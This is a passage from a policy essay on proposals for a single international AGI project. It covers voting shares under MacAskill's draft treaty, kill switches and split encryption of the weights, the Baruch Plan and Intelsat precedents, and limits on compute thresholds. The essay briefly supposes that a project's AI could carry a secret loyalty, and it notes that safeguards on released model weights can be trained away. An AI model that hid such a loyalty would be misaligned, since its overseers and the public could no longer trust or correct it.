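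A coalition is also harder to restrain from outside. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that after a large enough intelligence explosion, the first AGI project could become a de facto world government. A company is least likely to become one, because its own government can take it over first. Other countries might restrain a government project by threatening war or withholding chipmaking equipment. But a coalition would be militarily stronger, would have fewer potential adversaries, and could contain the whole chip supply chain. Bringing in more governments therefore adds checks inside the project but removes some outside it, so the internal checks have to be good.

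The same paper defends leaving most of the world out by arguing that going from one ruler to a hundred million represented citizens is a gain of eight orders of magnitude, while going from hundreds of millions to everyone alive adds only about one more. This is a reasonable way to count if the main aim is to avoid autocracy and have some diversity of moral views, but it will not persuade many of the people left out.

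### What the votes allow

MacAskill's treaty for "Intelsat for AGI" gives votes in proportion to equity. The United States gets 52%, the other eight founders share 15%, countries in good standing share 10%, and the remaining 23% is for sale to new members. Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. MacAskill intends this, because it makes decisions faster and because he thinks the United States would not join on worse terms.

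Major decisions need a two-thirds majority, which is supposed to constrain the United States. Whether it does depends on who buys the remaining equity, because companies can own shares but can't vote. The treaty doesn't specify whether the majority is two thirds of all equity or only of voting equity. If only voting equity counts, the American share of the vote rises as companies buy more of the remaining equity.

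| Who votes | American share of the votes | Two thirds alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Countries buy all 23% | 52/100 = 52% | No |
| Companies buy all 23% | 52/77 = 67.5% | Yes |
| Companies buy all 23%, and the 10% for countries in good standing carries no votes | 52/67 = 77.6% | Yes |

The second row also describes the project before anyone has bought any of the 23%. If new member countries bought slightly more than one of those 23 percentage points, the United States would drop below two thirds. The third row is a possible reading because the treaty lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, not as something that non-members in good standing receive. On that reading, new members would have to buy more than 11 points to bring the United States below two thirds.

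In the main text of his proposal, MacAskill adds a second test, which requires two thirds of the founding members to agree. With nine founders, the United States would need five others, and any four founders could block a decision. The draft treaty leaves this test out, perhaps by oversight. Major decisions include when to deploy a model, when to release its weights, and what limits to place on the principles it follows. MacAskill gives the example of a limit that prevents the AI from being loyal to any single country or person. Without the founders' test, the United States could sometimes remove that limit by itself.

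Even with the test, a supermajority requirement can only block decisions. Enforcing the agreement is also a major decision, and the members other than the United States together hold at most 48% of the votes, so they could never enforce it against the United States without its vote. Barring members from voting on their own violations would fix this, but the draft has no such rule.

The outside ban has weaker safeguards. MacAskill's list of major decisions includes choosing the project's contractor but not approving outside runs. On a plain reading, the United States could therefore license an American company's run and refuse a Japanese one by itself. The country with the most frontier developers would then decide which of its partners could have any. The draft is informal, though, and someone could argue that refusing permission counts as enforcement. MacAskill could fix this by adding approval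 of outside runs to the list.

The draft's arrangements are also interim, and members would have to replace them within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. If an intelligence explosion took only months, the interim voting arrangements would apply throughout the period in which the project could become a world government, and the United States could block any amendment it disliked.

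### Switches and keys

In addition to voting rules, MacAskill proposes two safeguards in case the United States seizes the data centres once AGI exists. First, half the project's data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of all the founding members would have access to kill switches that could shut the centres down. Second, if technically feasible, the project would encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founding members, so that nobody could read them unless two thirds of those members agreed. The draft treaty includes neither safeguard.

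For the encryption, he suggests Shamir's Secret Sharing. The project would hide the decryption key as the constant term of a random polynomial:

f(x) = key + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵

Each of the nine founders would get one point on this polynomial curve, regardless of its share of the votes. Any six founders could combine their points to recover the key, but five could learn nothing about it from theirs. The United States would therefore need five partners even if it held 67.5% of the votes.

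This protects a stored model better than a running one. Chips normally need the weights in readable form to run the model, so once six founders had agreed to use it, whoever controlled the building might be able to copy the weights. The kill switches partly address this risk, but the partners would have to notice the theft in time, and switching off a data centre would not stop a copy already running elsewhere.

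MacAskill concedes that the United States plausibly wouldn't accept foreign kill switches. In a milder version, which he credits to Lukas Finnveden, each founder would own some of the chips and could destroy only those. If the United States defected, it could take less, but it would still have its own chips, which might be enough. None of these safeguards would help if the founding governments agreed to keep the best AI from everyone else.

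### Wide access as the safeguard

Supporters of open AI development think that no set of rules inside a monopoly can make up for the lack of outsiders who have capable models of their own. In 2023, before the current proposals, Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching organisation fast.ai, warned that licensing powerful models would concentrate power in whoever kept full access to them. The same year, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argued that companies and open-source developers should be free to build AI, and that governments should use it to strengthen defences against misuse.

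Konwinski (2026), a co-founder of the software company Databricks, argues in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that restricting who can work at today's frontier makes catastrophic failure more likely. He writes that "Safety is error correction," and that medicine, aviation and engineering became safer because talented people could openly challenge assumptions and find mistakes. He wants institutions to share a research commons with enough resources to compete openly at the frontier.

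Konwinski argues against a frontier held by a few private companies, but his argument is even stronger against a ban that leaves one developer. If the project's AI had a secret loyalty, thousands of independent researchers with the weights and the means to train comparable models would have a better chance of finding it than a team of auditors the project appoints. People with capable AI of their own would also be harder to coerce. Under MacAskill's treaty, Konwinski's commons would need the project's permission to train above the threshold.

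Some accelerationists, who want AI development to go faster, deny the danger that the ban is meant to address. When the AI Futures Project, a research group headed by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, proposed that the United States and China temporarily pause frontier research, Semafor reported that accelerationists dismissed the idea that superintelligence will inevitably destroy humanity. Even a 5% chance would be reason enough for drastic measures, so supporters of a ban don't need to show that this outcome is inevitable. But if the critics are right that the risk is very small, a ban would have too little benefit to justify the power it gives the project.

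The main reply is that widely available AI could be misused. Nobody can recall published weights, and users can often remove a model's safeguards with a little more training. If ten million people had a model that could help design a pandemic virus, and one in a million wanted to, ten people would try. MacAskill favours distributing power, but still calls it "not an insane view" that only a few actors, or even one, should guide the world through a period when many could build such weapons or a misaligned superintelligence. Aviation can correct its errors because investigators study crashes and make later planes safer, but some AI failures might leave nobody alive to investigate them.

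Open access helps defenders as well as attackers, and which side gains more depends on the technology. Defenders can use a model to find and repair software flaws before attackers exploit them. But a new pathogen could spread for months before a vaccine reached most people, however good the defenders' AI was. Openness therefore looks safer for models that can't help much with biological weapons, which might still be very powerful in other ways.

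Countries can also limit dangerous development without giving one project control of the frontier. The AI Futures Project's plan would have the United States and China ban runaway intelligence explosions under a verified deal and delay superintelligence until 2040. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, part of that time would go to spreading the technology's power widely. Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* supports openness about the research itself, so that people could learn which work is dangerous and stop it. This would restore some of the outside scrutiny a monopoly removes, without giving everyone the model weights. However, published methods would also help anyone trying to catch up in secret.

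Hadshar and Davidson suggest something similar within a centralised design. The project would do only the main phase of training and safety testing, and would have to share models close to its best with many companies, which would refine and sell them. Outsiders would be slightly behind the frontier instead of shut out of it, but would still depend on the project to keep supplying models.

### Tradable shares and two vetoes

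Bostrom would spread power through ownership. Under his Open Global Investment model, even rival countries could buy shares in the regulated companies that build AGI, perhaps up to 20% for any one country. He thinks this would be much easier to achieve than a new international organisation because it is close to the present situation.

Bostrom argues that it would also be more equal than nationalisation. On the Gini scale, where 0 is perfect equality and 1 means that one person has everything, he puts global share ownership at roughly 0.90 to 0.92. An American government project would score about 0.96, even if every American had an equal stake in it, because 95.8% of the world's people would have none. Both are extremely unequal, and control could be distributed differently from profits. Bostrom gives the example of a company whose shares carry one, ten or a thousand votes. If 1% of the shares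 carried a thousand votes each and the rest carried one, the owners of that 1% would hold 91% of the votes.

American property law would protect foreign shareholders. The Constitution requires compensation when the government takes property, and foreigners can sue for it, whereas Congress can override a treaty by passing a later law. Bostrom thinks this makes shares a safer basis for international participation than a treaty, though he concedes that no legal protection would survive extreme enough political pressure.

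He also describes what he calls a dual veto. The company can refuse to build what the government wants, and the government can forbid what the company wants, whereas a state-run project needs only the government's approval. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* is more sceptical of company control, because corporate governance was not designed or tested to restrain political power. A chief executive with AGI might outwit the board, collude with it, or ignore it. Bostrom answers a similar worry from a reader by noting that the government could watch companies closely, and that people in a government laboratory might also attempt a power grab.

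Other critics object that the model assumes safeguards that don't exist. In *AI #132 Part 2* (2025), Zvi Mowshowitz goes through its conditions and finds that companies already develop AI and that Google, at least, has widely held shares. But he writes "whoops" beside strengthened corporate governance and a responsible government framework to indicate that they are missing. Bostrom agrees that the status quo only partly matches his model, but the missing conditions are the ones that would limit the companies' power.

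Bostrom takes no position on whether there should be one such company (OGI-1) or several (OGI-N), so his model neither requires nor rules out a ban. The one-company version could include a ban through the exclusive licence he describes, and the government could also waive antitrust law to let the chosen company buy its competitors.

The effectiveness of the dual veto also depends on the number of companies. If there are several, one that refuses to build a dangerous product may lose the business to another that agrees, as Bostrom acknowledges. A sole company would have no competitor to take its place, but the government could threaten to give the licence to someone else.

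## Would governments and AI companies accept the ban and keep to it?

Governments have at least twice tried to reserve a strategic new technology for a single international body. In 1946, the United States proposed that an international authority own all dangerous nuclear work, and the Soviet Union refused. In 1964, the United States and its allies founded Intelsat to build one global satellite communications system, and Intelsat kept a near-monopoly for over a decade.

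### The Baruch Plan

Advisers to a State Department committee under Dean Acheson wrote the nuclear proposal. David Lilienthal chaired the advisers, and the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer was their main technical expert. They assumed that inspections alone could not keep nuclear work peaceful, so they proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021, *International Control of Powerful Technology*). The authority would own the world's uranium mines and refineries, and only it could do work with military uses. Countries could still run power plants under its licence, with fuel it supplied. The authority would spread its own plants across several countries, so that no country would suddenly be far ahead if the arrangement collapsed.

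Under the Baruch Plan, only an international authority would have been lawfully allowed to do dangerous atomic work, which was supposed to make cheating easier to spot. Bernard Baruch, who presented the plan to the United Nations, explained in his speech that visible work by anyone else would be "an unambiguous danger signal", so inspectors wouldn't have to work out what the plant was for (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946).

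Baruch also made the plan harder for the Soviet Union to accept. Acheson's committee had left out enforcement to avoid suggesting mistrust, according to the US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. Baruch demanded swift punishment for violators, which the permanent members of the Security Council would be unable to veto. His plan began with a survey of Soviet uranium, before the United States gave up anything comparable, so the United States could have learned what it wanted to know and then walked away. Henry Wallace, the commerce secretary, objected that the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with, the secrecy of its uranium supplies and of its scientific progress, and that Baruch was asking it to give up both at once.

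Five days later, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the opposite order, in which countries would first ban nuclear weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then discuss how to verify compliance. Each country would set its own penalties, and the Security Council veto would stay. On 31 December 1946, the UN's Atomic Energy Commission backed Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote had no effect because the Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

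Better terms probably would not have saved the Baruch Plan. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* uses cables from Stalin's files to show that in November 1946 he approved adding permanent international inspection to the Soviet position, which was more flexible than it had looked in June. But he had started a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, and forty years later Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given it up. American support was weak too, as many officials expected the US monopoly to last for years. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that any one of several problems might have been enough to make the plan fail.

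A ban among allies on frontier development outside the project would avoid the most important of those problems. The Baruch Plan needed the agreement of the Soviet Union, the main US rival, whereas the United States, Britain and Japan could ban frontier training on their own territory without China's consent. This makes the ban much easier to agree on, but it also leaves China free to train frontier models.

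The dispute over who goes first would recur in a milder form. The allies would give up independent frontier work when they joined, but the United States would only later have to keep the promises that matter most to them, such as sharing control of a finished AGI. Overconfidence could also recur, since a government that expects to stay ahead has little reason to share control.

Inspection would also be difficult. Zaidi and Dafoe describe a trade-off in which monitoring thorough enough to reassure one side exposes the other side's secrets. Under MacAskill's narrower ban, an inspector working for the joint project would have to check that a company was not teaching its model to automate AI research. The inspector would see a competitor's most valuable training methods in the process.

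Other conditions for international control are worse for AI than they were for nuclear technology. Private companies lead the field and already earn a great deal from it. The dangers are also harder to demonstrate, whereas by 1946 everyone knew what had happened to Hiroshima. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) concludes from this history that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a monopoly. The obvious example is the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957 with much weaker powers than the failed plan had proposed.

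The Baruch episode shows that governments can adopt radical plans quickly after a shock. Seven months after Hiroshima, American officials had a detailed plan to hand their most powerful weapon to an international body. But by the middle of 1946, the administration had lost whatever hope it had in the plan and was negotiating mainly for propaganda. If AI produces a similar shock, supporters of a joint project may have less than a year to use it.

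### How long Intelsat stayed exclusive

The United States could have built a satellite system alone, but it chose an international one, Intelsat, to win influence in developing countries during the Cold War and to prevent the telephone company AT&T from building a private monopoly that served only rich countries. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes a quick agreement. Congress passed the enabling law in August 1962, and the founding members signed interim terms two years later. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes and could never fall below 50.5%, though important decisions also needed the support of members with another 12.5%.

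According to Forethought, the interim terms disallowed regional satellite systems. However, the *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Treaty Series, 1966) commits members to a "single global" system in its preamble, but none of its fifteen articles expressly forbids them to build another, and any member could leave on three months' notice. The commitment probably worked because nobody but the United States could break it. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system, but realised that they didn't have the technology. The United States also controlled all the rockets that could launch one.

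The allies accepted these terms partly because the United States had promised to renegotiate them. Under the permanent agreement, in force from February 1973, the American vote could not exceed 40%, and members gained a procedure for setting up separate systems. The new text, published in the United Nations Treaty Series as *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981), still kept the aim of a single global system. Domestic systems began to compete with Intelsat in the 1970s, followed by regional systems in the 1980s and fibre-optic cables in the 1990s. Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

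The United States had done more than any other member to create INTELSAT's monopoly, but it eventually allowed private American systems to compete. A US regulatory decision reproduced by JAXA, the Japanese space agency, let these systems sell or lease satellite capacity but not connect it to the public telephone network, in order to avoid "significant economic harm to INTELSAT".

Intelsat's members tolerated exclusivity for about nine years, while most of them had no alternative. Most of the founders in MacAskill's plan are in a similar position today, because they have too few chips to compete at the frontier. They would give up little by joining and would probably keep to the ban at first. They would be more tempted to leave as they became able to train frontier models themselves.

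Nine years might be enough for AGI, if the dangerous period is short. But a breach would matter more than it did for Intelsat, which lost some customers to a regional satellite system. One outside developer with automated AI R&D could erase the project's lead. MacAskill's draft treaty contains no rules on withdrawal. If it copied Intelsat's three months' notice, a member could leave legally and start a frontier training run before the others had agreed on a response.

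### Why governments might join

In Forethought's proposal, MacAskill starts with what the United States would gain from a joint project. Its partners would share the cost and contribute researchers, some of whom might refuse to help build AGI for America alone. American researchers might also be more willing to work for an international project and accept its strict security. Members could give the project priority for advanced chips and deny those chips to countries that broke the rules.

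A joint project would save the United States money only if the alternative were an American government project. If a training run cost $1 trillion, a 52% share would be $520 billion, compared with the full $1 trillion if the United States paid alone. But companies now pay for frontier training themselves, so the joint project would add $520 billion to current government spending, and the government would also have to ban those companies from frontier development outside the project.

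The allies could also apply pressure. ASML, a Dutch company, makes machines that are irreplaceable for producing the most advanced chips, and the Netherlands could refuse to supply them or threaten to sell them to China instead. Allies could close their markets to American AI, forbid their citizens to work on it, or threaten to build their own "Airbus for AGI", named after the European aircraft maker. MacAskill suggests that, at the extreme, some countries could threaten cyberattacks, strikes on data centres or even war if the United States went ahead alone.

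Several of these threats are weak. Withholding chipmaking machines would slow future production but leave existing data centres running, and the United States might already have enough chips to finish developing AGI. Supplying China would worsen the race that the project is supposed to end. The threat of an Airbus for AGI would disappear once the allies joined, because the ban would forbid them to build it. The allies should therefore settle the voting rules and safeguards before they accept the ban.

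MacAskill agrees that many of these demands are very unlikely to be met today. He thinks they would become more plausible if leaders believed an intelligence explosion was close, because countries left out would then fear losing all their power. He also argues that the threats need not be very credible, because the United States would keep control of most decisions and so would give up little. But that would also leave its partners with less to gain by joining.

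Bostrom considers it "very questionable" that all capable countries have the political will to give up their own projects, and calls the prospect of merging American and Chinese efforts quite remote. He adds that if circumstances changed enough to make such a merger possible, countries might also be willing to stop competing and buy shares in a leading American company. A crisis severe enough to make a ban feasible would therefore not necessarily lead to a joint government project.

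By December 2026, no government had adopted a ban on frontier AI development outside a joint international project. In September 2025, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralised control of AI by international bodies. The US government might accept an American-led project in which it held 52% of the votes more easily than a UN agency, but the ban would still require it to restrict its own leading companies.

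### What AI companies have said

The history of Intelsat suggests that governments could win over companies by letting them own part of the project. AT&T told regulators in 1960 that it wanted to build a satellite system, but Congress created a new company, COMSAT, to represent the United States in an international one. Telephone and telegraph companies received half of COMSAT's shares and six of its fifteen board seats. MacAskill would let large companies buy equity in the AGI project. But AI developers would lose a business that already has customers, whereas AT&T lost only one it hoped to have. Bostrom expects AI developers to resist a government project more than an arrangement that leaves them in charge.

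The leaders of the main AI companies have sometimes supported joint development, but usually with conditions and without asking for a ban on outside development. OpenAI's Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever suggested in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that leading governments might create a project to absorb many existing ones, or that developers could agree on how fast frontier capabilities may grow. They also wanted an international agency to inspect and audit all efforts above a threshold, which would let several developers stay in business under regulation. Altman later became less keen on government permission, telling the US Senate in May 2025 that requiring official approval before companies release powerful AI would be disastrous for America's lead.

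OpenAI's 2018 charter promises that if a safety-conscious project that shares its values comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping it. The charter gives a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger. This would not oblige OpenAI to make way for a joint project that had only just started, because the project would not yet be close to AGI. If the project hired Anthropic or Google DeepMind and pulled ahead, the promise might apply, but OpenAI would decide whether the project shared its values.

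Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has been the most consistent supporter of a joint project. In February 2025, he called for a "CERN for AGI" and a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency to monitor unsafe projects and deal with them. The monitoring body might shut some developers down, but he did not propose that only the joint project be allowed to train frontier models. At Davos in January 2026, he indicated that he would support a pause if every other company and country joined it. A ban covering only the United States and its allies would not meet that condition.

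Dario Amodei of Anthropic has preferred cooperation between democracies to a merger of their AI companies. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he proposed that a coalition of democracies gain a clear lead by securing the chip supply chain and limiting their adversaries' access, and then offer other countries a share of the benefits. His coalition resembles MacAskill's but has no joint project. At Davos in January 2026, Amodei argued that if the United States stopped selling chips to China, the remaining competition would be between people like him and Hassabis, who could reach an agreement. The antitrust waiver he requested in September 2026 was for safety talks between companies that would remain separate.

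These statements are better evidence that companies would negotiate than that they would comply. Each leader can endorse a joint project while expecting his own company to be at the centre of it. A ban would leave some companies out, and their leaders might then withdraw their support.

### Detecting a forbidden training run

A training run of 10^27 FLOP, the threshold in MacAskill's treaty, is hard to hide today. To finish it in a month, a developer needs roughly a million chips like Nvidia's H100. With their cooling and other equipment, the chips would use about 1.4 gigawatts, more than most nuclear reactors produce. Chip sellers, electricity companies and anyone studying satellite images could notice. Spreading the run over a year would cut the number of chips to about 79,000, which is still a very large purchase.

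MAGIC would at first rely on cloud-computing companies to block large training runs. In 2023, Hausenloy and colleagues cited an estimate that fewer than 100 organisations, and probably about 30, could assemble enough chips for state-of-the-art training. But Google and some other developers own their data centres, so they would have to block their own runs. Governments would also need to track the chips, starting with those sold before any chip directory existed.

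Baruch's "danger signal" works less well for AI, because companies use the same chips to train models and to run them for customers. A large data centre is therefore not evidence of a violation. Inspectors would have to see what the chips were doing, which raises the problem of trade secrets again.

Governments might also hide their own projects. Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project as evidence that MAGIC could protect its research, because the US military kept the project's nature secret even though it employed 130,000 people at its peak. The same example suggests that a member state could conceal a forbidden project. But the Soviet Union learned about the Manhattan Project through spies, and the members of a joint project would presumably keep spying on each other.

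### A threshold that weakens every year

Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computation. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that the computation needed for a given level of performance halves about every 8 months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. This is close to the factor of three a year that MIRI uses. If a model needs 10^27 FLOP when the ban begins, then after t months an equally capable one needs:

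C(t) = 10^27 × 2^(−t/8)

| Years after the ban begins | FLOP needed | H100s for a one-month run | FLOP if the halving time is 5 or 14 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^27 | 1,000,000 | 10^27 |
| 2 | 1.3 × 10^26 | 125,000 | 3.6 × 10^25 or 3.0 × 10^26 |
| 4 | 1.6 × 10^25 | 16,000 | 1.3 × 10^24 or 9.3 × 10^25 |
| 6 | 2.0 × 10^24 | 2,000 | 4.6 × 10^22 or 2.8 × 10^25 |

After four years, a model that once needed a million chips running for a month could be trained on Jupiter, the German public supercomputer. After six years, 2,000 chips would be enough, and they would fit in an ordinary data centre. Newer chips would reduce the number further.

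The estimate is based on language models released between 2012 and 2023, and future progress could be quite different. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that much of the past improvement appears only in large training runs, so small developers may catch up more slowly than the table suggests. But automated AI R&D could make progress much faster. The project would probably have it first, and members would need to stop its discoveries from leaking to developers who could use them while staying below the threshold.

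Hausenloy and colleagues propose that MAGIC lower its compute threshold over time. It would have to halve the threshold about every eight months to keep developers from reaching the same capability. They also want a monitoring agency to check that developers below the threshold use the best safety techniques. They concede that a compute threshold may eventually become unworkable, once dangerous models are small and cheap enough.

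Forethought's draft lets the project change the limit for the same reason, but a project that only wanted to stay ahead might not need to. Outside models could improve through better methods under a fixed limit, but the project could keep its lead by using the same methods with far more chips. A fixed limit would become a problem once a run just below 10^27 FLOP could produce AI that automates AI R&D, because the draft requires neither approval nor oversight for such a run. The project would have to lower the limit before anyone reached that point, without knowing exactly when that would be.

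Each reduction would be harder to agree on than the last. It would apply to more developers, and members would give up more because by then they could afford to train the forbidden models themselves.
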